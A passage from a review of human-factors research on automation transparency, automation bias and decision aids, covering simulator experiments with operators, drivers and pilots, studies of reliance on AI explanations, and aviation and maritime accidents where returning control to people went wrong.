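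More detail about reasons can also do harm. In two experiments with an agent called RoboLeader, people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and the agent sometimes recommended a new route. One group got only the recommendation, another also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third got both plus the age of the information. In the first experiment, people who got a reason chose better routes and were less inclined to accept the agent's recommendations uncritically. Adding the age of the information removed this benefit.

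The researchers suspect that people did not know what to make of a report's age, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared. In the second experiment, where participants could also see information about both routes, the agent's reasons did not help anyone much, and they seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. A reason is probably most useful when the operator cannot easily work it out alone. Like Mercado's experiment, these two measured how people handled recommendations, not how they managed without the agent.

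### How good is the evidence for the model?

The model's developers were confident. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, wrote that people's performance had consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Three years later, Skraaning and colleagues went through the published tests and found a much less regular pattern:

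- *Performance* sometimes improved from level to level as the model predicts, and sometimes did not.
- *Workload* mostly showed weak effects or none that were statistically significant.
- *Trust* rose convincingly in some experiments, but in others only in part of the data.
- *Situation awareness* was missing from several of the tests. Where researchers had measured it, they found small effects, or in one experiment with a robot following a path, no effect.

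Skraaning and colleagues also objected that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, and sometimes within one display. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft had noticed this too in their 2020 review of the research. If "level 2" means something different in each experiment, the experiments do not test a single model. Skraaning's group also wanted comparisons with a display that had none of the three levels.

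The objection about inconsistency is easy to confirm. Chen and colleagues' original report lists an agent's past performance under both the second and third levels. The supply robot's basic display already showed the strongest influence on its reasoning, which belongs at the second level. The haloes marked uncertainty about objects already present, although in the model, uncertainty is part of predicting the future. It is therefore hard to tell which kind of information made the difference.

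This criticism does not invalidate the results of Mercado and Stowers. People can judge a plan better when they know more about it, whether or not the information fits into three levels. But the criticism does undermine the model's use as a guide to designing displays, because a designer who follows it still has to decide what to put on the screen and cannot count on a benefit. Chen's group does not seem to have answered the criticism in print.

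It is also still uncertain how much these displays add to people's workload. The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites an experiment by Helldin and others in which people classified targets with an automated aid. Information about the accuracy of the aid's sensors helped them classify more targets correctly, but they took longer and had a higher workload. The added workload probably depends largely on how quickly people can read the display and what else they have to do.

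### Showing nuclear crews the automation

Almost all of this research used military tasks, often with students. Skraaning and Jamieson, however, tested transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Their *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on two quite different kinds of automation.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protections and interlocks. An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions are met. For example, it might stop a pump from starting while the valve in front of it is closed. An operator who presses the start button and gets no response can't tell whether the pump is broken or the interlock is blocking it. A display that shows the interlock's status lets the operator see whether it is blocking the pump. In both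 experiments, crews performed better when the display showed what such automation was doing.

In the third experiment, a computer carried out operating procedures by itself and separate displays showed the crew what it was doing, but this transparency did not bring the same benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that the transparency principle extends to automation that behaves like an agent. The SAT model is entirely about agents, so the best evidence from professionals supports transparency for automation that the model was not designed for.

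Overload is one likely reason for the difference. Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. This may well be the third experiment, since they cite the paper on these three experiments as the source. If the crew had to watch the plant and also follow the agent on its own displays, they had to keep track of both and relate one to the other. The busy frigate coordinators with a table of changes may have had a similar problem.

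The displays may also have differed in how much new information they gave operators. Automation inside a component usually works out of sight and can block or counteract what operators do, so a display of it gives them information they could not otherwise get. A display of procedure steps may add little, because crews know their procedures well and can often infer from the state of the plant which step the computer has reached.

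A third possibility is that the crew's role mattered more than the display. With component automation, operators are still running the plant and look for information because they need it for their next action. When a computer executes the procedure, they mostly watch, and a better display does not reverse the shift to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described.

These explanations are compatible, and the experiments can't tell them apart because the third one changed both the automation and how the crew saw it. To test them separately, researchers could give crews the same procedure automation twice, showing its activity once on separate displays and once next to the pumps and valves it operates. They should also make the automation stop partway through, because Skraaning and Jamieson's summary of their results covers human performance in general and gives no separate finding for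 crews taking back control.

### Noticing a failure the car has not detected

Transparency could matter most when automation fails without warning. If a car has not detected a pedestrian, it cannot warn the driver, but it can show her which objects it has detected and where it is about to go. She can compare this with the road and notice that the pedestrian is missing from the display.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea with 48 drivers in a simulator, and unlike most research on transparency, they did measure whether people took over. The automated car drove through a town, and six times it failed to respond properly to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Each driver had one of four displays, which appeared to lie over the road ahead:

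- *No extra information.*
- *Detected objects*: coloured boxes around the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that the car had detected.
- *Planned path*: a green line showing where the car would go in the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance.
- *Both*: the boxes and the green line together.

In a silent failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran straight into the hazard, or both happened. The driver took over by braking or steering, then rated her awareness of the situation, her sense of safety and her trust in the car.

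Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale than drivers without extra information. Adding the green line to the boxes brought the ratings back down, which Wang and colleagues attribute to clutter or overload. The green line mainly raised trust. Compared with no extra information, trust was about 16 points higher with the line alone and 21 points higher with both. The average for all drivers was 46.

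The increase in trust, which Wang and colleagues regard as an advantage, is worrying because drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard. By Chen and colleagues' standard, a display that exposes failures should make people trust the car less. Some of the trust may have been justified, since the car drove properly between the failures, but a smooth green line can also make a car look more competent than it is.

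The displays did not clearly help people take over. Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 analysed events, and their success did not differ reliably between displays. Visibility mattered far more than the choice of display. Drivers intervened about a second earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when it was hidden at first, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. These differences are large, because drivers took over on average only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened.

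Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware. Drivers with a display rated their awareness higher, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. In a statistical model that multiplies the strengths of these two links, each display had a significant indirect effect on success. But drivers rated their awareness after the event, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who has just braked in time is likely to feel that she was aware, so success may have raised the ratings instead of the other way round. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

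The lack of a direct effect is not conclusive either. With only 12 drivers for each display, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures. Their own simulation paused as soon as a driver took over, so the experiment could not measure how well people drove afterwards.

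Drivers in this test also had good reason to be alert, because they had practised with one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive. On the road, a driver might go months without meeting one. To notice a missing box, she has to see the pedestrian and then realise that the car has not marked him. The display can therefore help a driver who is supervising the car to act sooner or with more certainty, but one who is looking at her phone will miss both the pedestrian and the missing box.

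### Information for a driver who isn't looking

A driver who is busy with something else can still feel a vibration. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, used an armband with two small vibrating devices to tell drivers what was coming up on the road. Five vibration patterns stood for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a road closure. These signals were about the road rather than the automation, but they had the same aim of keeping people informed so that they would have less to find out later.

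The analysis covered 134 students, who sat in a mock-up of a self-driving car and played the game Fruit Ninja on a phone. About half wore an armband that vibrated 25 seconds before each event, and had spent ten minutes learning its vibration patterns. Students with the armband correctly identified 4.33 of the five events on average, compared with 3.25 for those without it. They looked up at the road 36 times during 16 minutes of driving, compared with 134 times for the others, and seemed to play the game equally well.

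The better identification is partly expected, since the students had just learned which event each vibration pattern meant. It is still impressive, because the screen went blank five seconds after the vibration, while students without the armband could watch the road until just before the car reacted. But the armband reliably improved answers about what would happen next only for the road closure. Students also did worse with roadworks than with the other events, probably because its vibration pattern was too similar to the one for an animal on the road.

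Pandey measured people's awareness but not their ability to take back control. The car never asked anyone to take over, and its steering wheel and pedals did not work, so it is unclear whether the armband would make a driver quicker or safer when taking over. Looking up less often made it easier to keep playing, but it could be dangerous in a car that still needs supervision. The armband covers only five events. If the car fails to detect one of them, the driver will feel nothing and have less reason than before to look up.

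## How explanations and diagnoses bias the operator's decision

Operators often have access to evidence that contradicts a wrong diagnosis. The students who followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis could open every reading that contradicted it, and most did. Airline pilots have made similar mistakes in simulators, some while the aircraft's shaking contradicted the aid. Operators make these mistakes in different ways, so a remedy that works for one may not help another.

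### How wrong advice gets through

Some operators accept an aid's diagnosis without checking it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* summarises two experiments by Bahner and others that used a similar life-support simulation and an aid like AFIRA. When the aid named the wrong fault, 21% of participants in one experiment and 75% in the other followed it. Most of those who followed it had been accepting the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly. Only a minority of the participants who checked everything necessary made the error.

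These results are too far apart for either figure to serve as a general rate of automation bias. Other work is one reason people check less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. An operator taking back control nearly always has such tasks, because she has to keep the car in its lane or the oxygen in range while she judges the diagnosis.

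Other operators follow the aid even with contrary evidence in front of them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put pilots in a simulator where the computer falsely reported an engine fire. All the pilots shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that after such a message they would only reduce the power to idle. Many also remembered other signs of fire, which the simulator had not produced.

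These false memories make it hard to say whether the pilots discounted the evidence. A pilot who trusts a fire warning over a normal temperature reading has made a judgement, perhaps a defensible one, but a pilot who believes the temperature was high sees no conflict to judge. The AutoCAMS experiments suggest that people more often miss such a conflict than knowingly override the evidence, since only one student there knew about all the contradictory readings and still followed AFIRA.

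An aid can also mislead an operator who checks it carefully, by determining which options she considers. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked pilots to reroute a flight around bad weather. With the simplest version of the software, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. A second version could also search for a route that met limits the pilot set. The third proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

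Pilots who saw the computer's route before considering others explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept it when it was poor. The software assumed the weather forecast was correct, so it could propose a route that was sensible only if the storms moved exactly as predicted. A pilot could check that route's distance and fuel and find no mistake. She had to compare it with a route further from the storms to see the problem, and she was less likely to think of one when a finished plan was already on the screen.

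In all these cases, the operator received wrong advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish this from the case where an aid that has always worked gives no advice. An operator who gets no advice at least knows that she has to find the fault herself.

### Pilots and a wrong icing diagnosis

An instructive test of how wrong advice affects professionals comes from aviation. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Ice in either place can cause a stall, in which the iced surface stops producing the force it should, but the two stalls require nearly opposite recoveries. The pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and usually retracting the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one stall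 for the other makes it worse.

Pilots have little information about ice on their aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots named visual checks as their main way of detecting and diagnosing ice. But pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, and at night they may not see much of the wings. Bragg's project aimed to build a system that would detect the effect of ice on the aircraft and report it to the crew.

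Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays meant to help pilots respond to in-flight icing. They assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended what to do. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, with ice on the wings in eight, ice on the tailplane in eight and no ice in four. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls that a pilot would feel in real icing. Both displays were correct 70% of the time.

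Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Combining the results for the two displays, Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information. Pilots mostly made mistakes by following the aid when the shaking of the aircraft contradicted it.

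By these figures, the aid did more harm than good. If it is right 70% of the time, pilots who use it will stall about 39% of the time, compared with 30% without it. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate of pilots flying without it. The real threshold is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that pilots would be no more inclined to follow a better aid when it was wrong.

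Wrong information hurt pilots' performance more on the command display, which gave instructions, than on the status display, which showed only where the ice was. It also hurt more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot can carry out an instruction at once, but one who knows only that the ice is on the tail still has to think of the response, and may notice while doing so that the controls don't feel the way they should with tail ice.

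Two papers disagree about what the command display showed. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, it gave the location of the ice as well as the recommended response. According to Bragg's paper, which Sarter co-wrote, it gave only the response. If Bragg's paper is correct, the pilots with the command display had no diagnosis to compare with what they felt, and the extra harm may have come partly from that. A designer could then reduce the harm by showing both the diagnosis and the response.

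Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues would still use a command display for a problem as urgent as a stall, where the pilot has to act immediately even at the risk of acting wrongly. That makes sense only if the aid is right often enough. A pilot who followed an aid that was right 70% of the time would often turn a manageable situation into a stall.

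Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, compared four aids in a military task. One only organised information, and the other three also supported the decision to different degrees. Correct advice of every kind improved performance. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were without any aid, and according to Manzey's review of the results, the loss was greatest when the aid recommended one choice as the best.

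The AutoCAMS students do not fit this pattern, since they followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with advice as without it. Each spacecraft fault had one correct repair, which the students had learned, so the advice added little once they had accepted the diagnosis. The icing pilots had to choose a response in seconds, sometimes for a condition they hardly knew. Recommendations are probably most dangerous when the operator would otherwise have had to work out what to do.

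### What a check costs

Operators should not necessarily check every diagnosis, because checking takes time and finds fewer errors when the aid is more accurate. Suppose a plant has 100 faults, an aid diagnoses each one, and a check takes 20 seconds and catches 90% of the aid's errors. Checking every diagnosis takes 2,000 seconds, however accurate the aid is. The table shows what the operator gains by spending that time.

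| Aid is correct | Wrong diagnoses in 100 faults | Errors caught | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 10 | 9 | 222 s |
| 95% | 5 | 4.5 | 444 s |
| 99% | 1 | 0.9 | 2,222 s |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 22,222 s |

Catching one error takes, on average, *t* / ((1 − *r*) × *c*), where *t* is the time per check, *r* is the share of diagnoses that are correct and *c* is the share of errors that a check catches. When an aid improves from 95% to 99% correct, this time rises fivefold. At 99.9%, the operator spends more than six hours checking for every error she finds.

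Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the consequences of an error. If a wrong repair wastes ten minutes, checking an aid that is 95% accurate takes 2,000 seconds and saves 2,700. With a 99% accurate aid, the same checking saves only 540 seconds, so an operator who stops checking is using her time sensibly. If a wrong repair can burst a vessel, checking is worthwhile with either aid. But the operator spends time checking every day and may never see a vessel burst. If her employer tells her to check everything and also judges her by how quickly she clears alarms, those demands conflict.

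The students in Berlin behaved roughly as this calculation predicts. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, they did 97.6% of the necessary checks for faults that needed only two readings, 93.1% for those that needed three or four, and 91.1% for those that also required an intervention. As the session went on, they kept up the necessary checks but looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. This looks more like saving effort than carelessness, but an operator who skips those extra readings might miss a sign of something unexpected.

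The calculation is too optimistic because it treats *c*, the share of errors caught, as fixed. People who have confirmed dozens of correct diagnoses may open the right display and take nothing in, as several of the Berlin students did. If *c* falls from 90% to 50%, each error caught takes 4,000 seconds of checking with an aid that is right 99% of the time.

The operator may also not have time to check the advice. A driver seven seconds from a collision cannot spend 20 seconds on a check, so the car should give advice only if it is reliable enough for her to follow unchecked.

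### Whether reasons help

Experiments on AI advice mostly suggest that explaining a diagnosis will not help the operator spot errors in it, even though the explanation shows the reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their answers. Adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

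A newer experiment with a language model had a similar result. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the model's help. When its answers came with explanations, people relied more on both the correct and the incorrect ones. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

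Explanations can persuade people without informing them, because a fluent reason makes a conclusion seem better supported, and a reader who does not know the subject cannot easily tell whether the reason is true. Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, found that showing people the algorithm behind an aid affected how much they trusted it, whether the explanation was text or a graphic. A change in trust helps an operator only if it brings her trust closer to the aid's actual reliability.

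Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that earlier explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because they did not save people any work. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people will ignore it and either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. In five experiments, 731 participants had to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

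A maze suits this argument unusually well because anyone can check whether a line drawn through it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding the route. Few control-room faults have an answer that is so easy to check. Fok and Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation helps people decide better than they or the AI would alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation, and that most explanations do not.

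The two positions agree more than they seem to. A good explanation reduces *t* in the calculation above. If it cuts a check from 20 seconds to five, the checking time per error caught with a 99% aid falls from 2,222 seconds to 556, close to the figure for a 95% aid with 20-second checks. An explanation that doesn't shorten the check leaves that time unchanged and may lead the operator to expect fewer errors.

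Some of the reasons a diagnosis aid can give are therefore much more useful than others. If an aid reports a blocked oxygen valve, the reason "oxygen is low" may be true, but it is useless for checking the diagnosis because a faulty sensor would produce the same reading. "Oxygen is low and so is the flow through the valve" is better because it includes the reading that distinguishes the two faults, which the operator can check in a few seconds. Adding what she should see if the diagnosis is wrong would help even more.

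Nobody seems to have directly tested explanations that point operators to particular readings while they are taking back control. Unlike in a maze, the aid chooses which readings to mention, and an aid that has misdiagnosed the fault may choose the ones that fit its mistake. An operator who checks only those readings will then confirm the wrong diagnosis.

### Showing how sure the aid is

An aid that is right 70% of the time may be nearly always right in some conditions and little better than a guess in others. An operator who knows only the overall figure can't tell which situation she is in. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to adjust their trust while they work, as the system's performance varies or other sources contradict it. A display of the system's confidence gives them a basis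 for making those adjustments.

*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) gives the example of a satellite navigation device that displays its confidence in its own directions. Confidence would be high when the device is receiving strong signals from many satellites and its maps are new. The device would estimate this from the quality of its data, not from how often its directions had been right.

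In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price gives as 70%. The other half saw the aid's continually updated confidence in the current case, next to its confidence in the previous few.

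Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and judged the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, pilots without the display made twice as many errors and were especially likely to follow wrong advice when they were busy. Pilots with the display were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This may be the most useful result for somebody taking back control, because her first response to a half-understood situation will often be wrong and she then needs to abandon it quickly.

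The display helps the operator choose which diagnoses to check. Suppose that the aid with five errors in 100 faults marks 20 of its diagnoses as uncertain, and that four of the five errors are among them. If she checks only those 20, she catches 3.6 errors in 400 seconds, or one every 111 seconds. But because she leaves the other 80 unchecked, 1.4 wrong diagnoses get through, compared with 0.5 when she checks everything.

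In this example, if the errors are spread evenly over the certain and uncertain diagnoses, the display saves the operator time but helps her catch almost no errors, and she will trust the unmarked diagnoses more than she should. Price makes this criticism of an experiment by Spain and Bliss (2009), in which people searched images for targets and followed an aid more readily when its stated confidence was high. That confidence always matched the real chance that a target was present, whereas a real aid can have good data and still reach the wrong conclusion. Participants also trusted the aid more when the experimenters introduced it as an expert system, although it worked no differently.

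In Price's own experiment, people chose prescription drug plans with the help of an aid that showed its confidence as a number, a bar, a pie chart, a colour or a face, among other forms. None of the displays made a difference to trust or performance, even compared with no confidence display. Price concluded that whether such information helps may depend on the type of task, and that designers should test a display against a control group before they pay for it.

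Differences between the tasks could explain the results. A shopper already comparing prices and coverage gets one more number to consider, while a pilot in icing has a few seconds to choose between two responses, and the simulator shakes if she picks the wrong one. This makes the pilots' results more relevant to handovers. McGuirl and Sarter's display made a 70%-accurate aid safer to use, but they had no group without an aid, so it remains unclear whether the pilots would have been safer still with the aid switched off.

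Pilots in both groups were also supposed to watch a panel for equipment failures, which occurred once per session. Every pilot missed them. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display did not add to the demands on pilots' attention. Price objects that a task every pilot failed can't be used to tell whether one display was more demanding than the other.

### Practising failures and deciding first

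Warning people that an aid can fail does little to stop them from following it when it is wrong. Many of the Berlin students followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis despite such a warning. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that both experts and beginners are susceptible to automation bias, and that training does not easily remove it in either group. A second person may not help either, since later work by Mosier and others found that crews of two were as prone to the bias as pilots flying alone.

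Experiencing a failure has a clearer effect, as the second Berlin experiment showed. The experiments by Bahner and others also suggest this, since participants who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, checked its diagnoses less thoroughly.

Seeing an aid fail during training presumably affects an operator by changing how often she expects it to be wrong. If she believes the aid is right 99% of the time, she expects to spend 2,222 seconds checking for each error she finds. If she believes it is right 95% of the time, she expects to spend 444. When the aid is in fact right 99% of the time, training that lowers her estimate to 95% gives her a false belief that makes her safer. An employer may accept this if a wrong repair is very expensive, but if it is cheap, the training wastes time and may lead operators to reject good advice.

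Making people answerable for the result also seems to help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid if they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In effect, an error then has worse consequences for the person who decides whether to check.

None of these measures deals with the pilots who examined the computer's route and never thought of another. The natural remedy is to ask for the operator's own view before the aid gives its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that showed it only on request. The 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. With these designs, they followed wrong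 advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation straight away.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who generally like to think hard about problems benefited more from these designs than others did. A company that chose its displays by asking its staff would probably reject the most effective ones, as operators' fondness for replay also suggests.

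An operator returning to the loop may have no view yet, so asking her to decide before she sees the computer's diagnosis may make her guess, and committing to a guess can bias her as much as the computer's diagnosis would. Deciding first also delays every response, including the majority in which the aid would have been right. A plant where operators have minutes to spare could require it only before repairs that are hard to undo. Drivers have no time for it, and pilots dealing with icing may not either, though a pilot could say beforehand which signs would make her suspect ice on the tail.

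## Accidents in which the return of control went wrong

Unlike researchers running an experiment, who choose what fails, accident investigators work backwards from the outcome, using recordings and survivors' memories. They can show what information reached a crew and when, but not what the same crew would have done with better information. In three of the accidents below, however, another crew had dealt with much the same fault and landed safely, which allows a rough comparison.

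### An autopilot at the limit of its control

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle and then failed. The uneven thrust turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move. Instead, the autopilot held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, which it could do by only about 23 degrees.

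The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives these values from the flight recorder:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | 250 knots |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left | 243 knots |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | about 3° left | falling |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level | falling |
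| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | 225 knots |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, returning to centre | 64° right | 221 knots |

The bank angle looked harmless until about 10:14, but the wheel's position had indicated a growing problem for more than a minute. The crew were busy with the engine. The captain had ordered a restart at 41,000 feet, although the engine could be expected to restart only below 30,000. As the aircraft kept slowing, he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to centre within about four seconds, which removed the correction that had been slowing the roll. The aircraft rolled over and fell almost 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The captain regained control once he came out of the clouds and could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

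During the fall, the crew had correct information on the panel but could no longer believe or interpret it. Both pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed, because the displays had rotated to an extreme angle. The captain looked at all three indicators and they agreed, and the NTSB concluded that they were probably right and the pilots were disoriented. The flight engineer believed the other three engines had failed too, when they were running at or near idle.

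The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also cited research on how long pilots need to go from monitoring to flying.

An earlier explanation might well have prevented this accident. A message that the autopilot was running out of roll control and needed rudder could have come at 10:13:10, when the wings were still nearly level and the 64-degree bank was a hundred seconds away. The captain had practised engine failures in 11 simulator sessions during his initial training, so he mainly needed a reminder. But he could already see the wheel turning as the autopilot compensated, and the first officer told him about the falling airspeed and later the bank. He might not have acted on one more light on the panel either. The crew may also have been tired,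 since it was past two in the morning in Taipei, where they had started almost ten hours earlier.

### A handover without a stated cause

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which no longer protected the aircraft against a stall.

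The pilot flying took over and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds". He then read out messages from the fault display in what the BEA calls a disorganised manner. These messages were about the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law, both consequences of the fault. The display showed no message about the disagreement between the airspeed measurements.

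The handover did not state the cause, an obvious flaw, but the copilots worked it out within seconds. They did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to hold suitable values of pitch and thrust. The message "airspeed unreliable" alone would have repeated what they already knew. Adding the pitch and thrust to hold would have made it more useful.

The flight director may have made matters worse. It draws bars on the main display to show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the autopilot disconnected, but the crew did not switch off the flight director, and the bars came back several times with commands to climb. The BEA thought the pilot might have followed them, though no recording shows where he was looking.

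The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51 while the pilot kept pulling the nose up. It stopped at about the time the captain returned, when the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The measured airspeeds had become so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

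The captain therefore came back to a cockpit with no stall warning and had to work out the situation from displays that made little sense. A steady warning would have helped him most. It is less clear that it would have helped the copilots, who had already heard it for almost a minute without reacting correctly. The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall and that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Its 41 recommendations covered training, the captain's replacement, certification and cockpit design. Surprise probably contributed too. A better message could have left the copilots less to work out while startled, but they would still have lacked practice in flying by hand in these conditions.

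### A function missing from the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air seemed too steep. MCAS took this angle from only one of the two sensors, and pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. Skraaning and colleagues reproduce emails between the developers and the regulator to show that Boeing had chosen to keep MCAS invisible.

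On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading far too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. Software called MCAS then began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times with the trim switch, then gave control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed about twelve minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. The crew needed to know that MCAS was moving the tail because of one bad sensor, and that they could stop it by cutting power to the trim motor. An alert for disagreeing sensors should have given them a clue, but a software error had disabled it on most of these aircraft.

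The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew did not know about MCAS either, but a third pilot was in the cockpit, and the captain cut the power to the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta. His log entry mentioned the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings but not the shaking control column or the runaway trim. The next crew therefore had no explanation from either the aircraft or the previous crew.

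After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines how the fault would appear and which procedure to use. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 encountered the fault shortly after take-off. They cut the power to the electric trim, but the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel far enough. The electric trim then came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board. Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's handling of speed and thrust.

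*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* describes the crashes as a catastrophic failure of automation transparency. That is fair, but poor transparency alone does not explain the outcomes. The first of these three crews recovered without an explanation of MCAS, and the third crashed after airlines had received one. An explanation would probably have improved the chances of the Lion Air crew that crashed. But the larger fault was in software that acted repeatedly and powerfully on data from a single sensor. Indonesian investigators listed that design alongside the missing guidance, the certification assumptions about pilots' reactions, and poor maintenance and record-keeping.

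### A lost signal and a convincing chart

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its speed and heading and cannot allow for drift caused by wind and current. It signaled the change with about a second of faint chirping and a few small letters on its screen. The autopilot treated the estimates as real positions and steered by them.

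Some 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe how the electronic chart kept showing the ship on its intended route. The chart combined its sources into one position and did not show how good the data were. The crew also overlooked nearby boats, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water. An officer saw a buoy on the radar near where he expected one and took it for the right buoy.

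A better message would probably have been enough here, and this is clearer than in the aircraft accidents. The receiver had the necessary information from the start, the crew had more than a day to act on it, and they had a separate radio navigation system to check their position. A message on the chart itself reading "Position estimated, no satellite signal for 20 hours" would have been hard to misunderstand.

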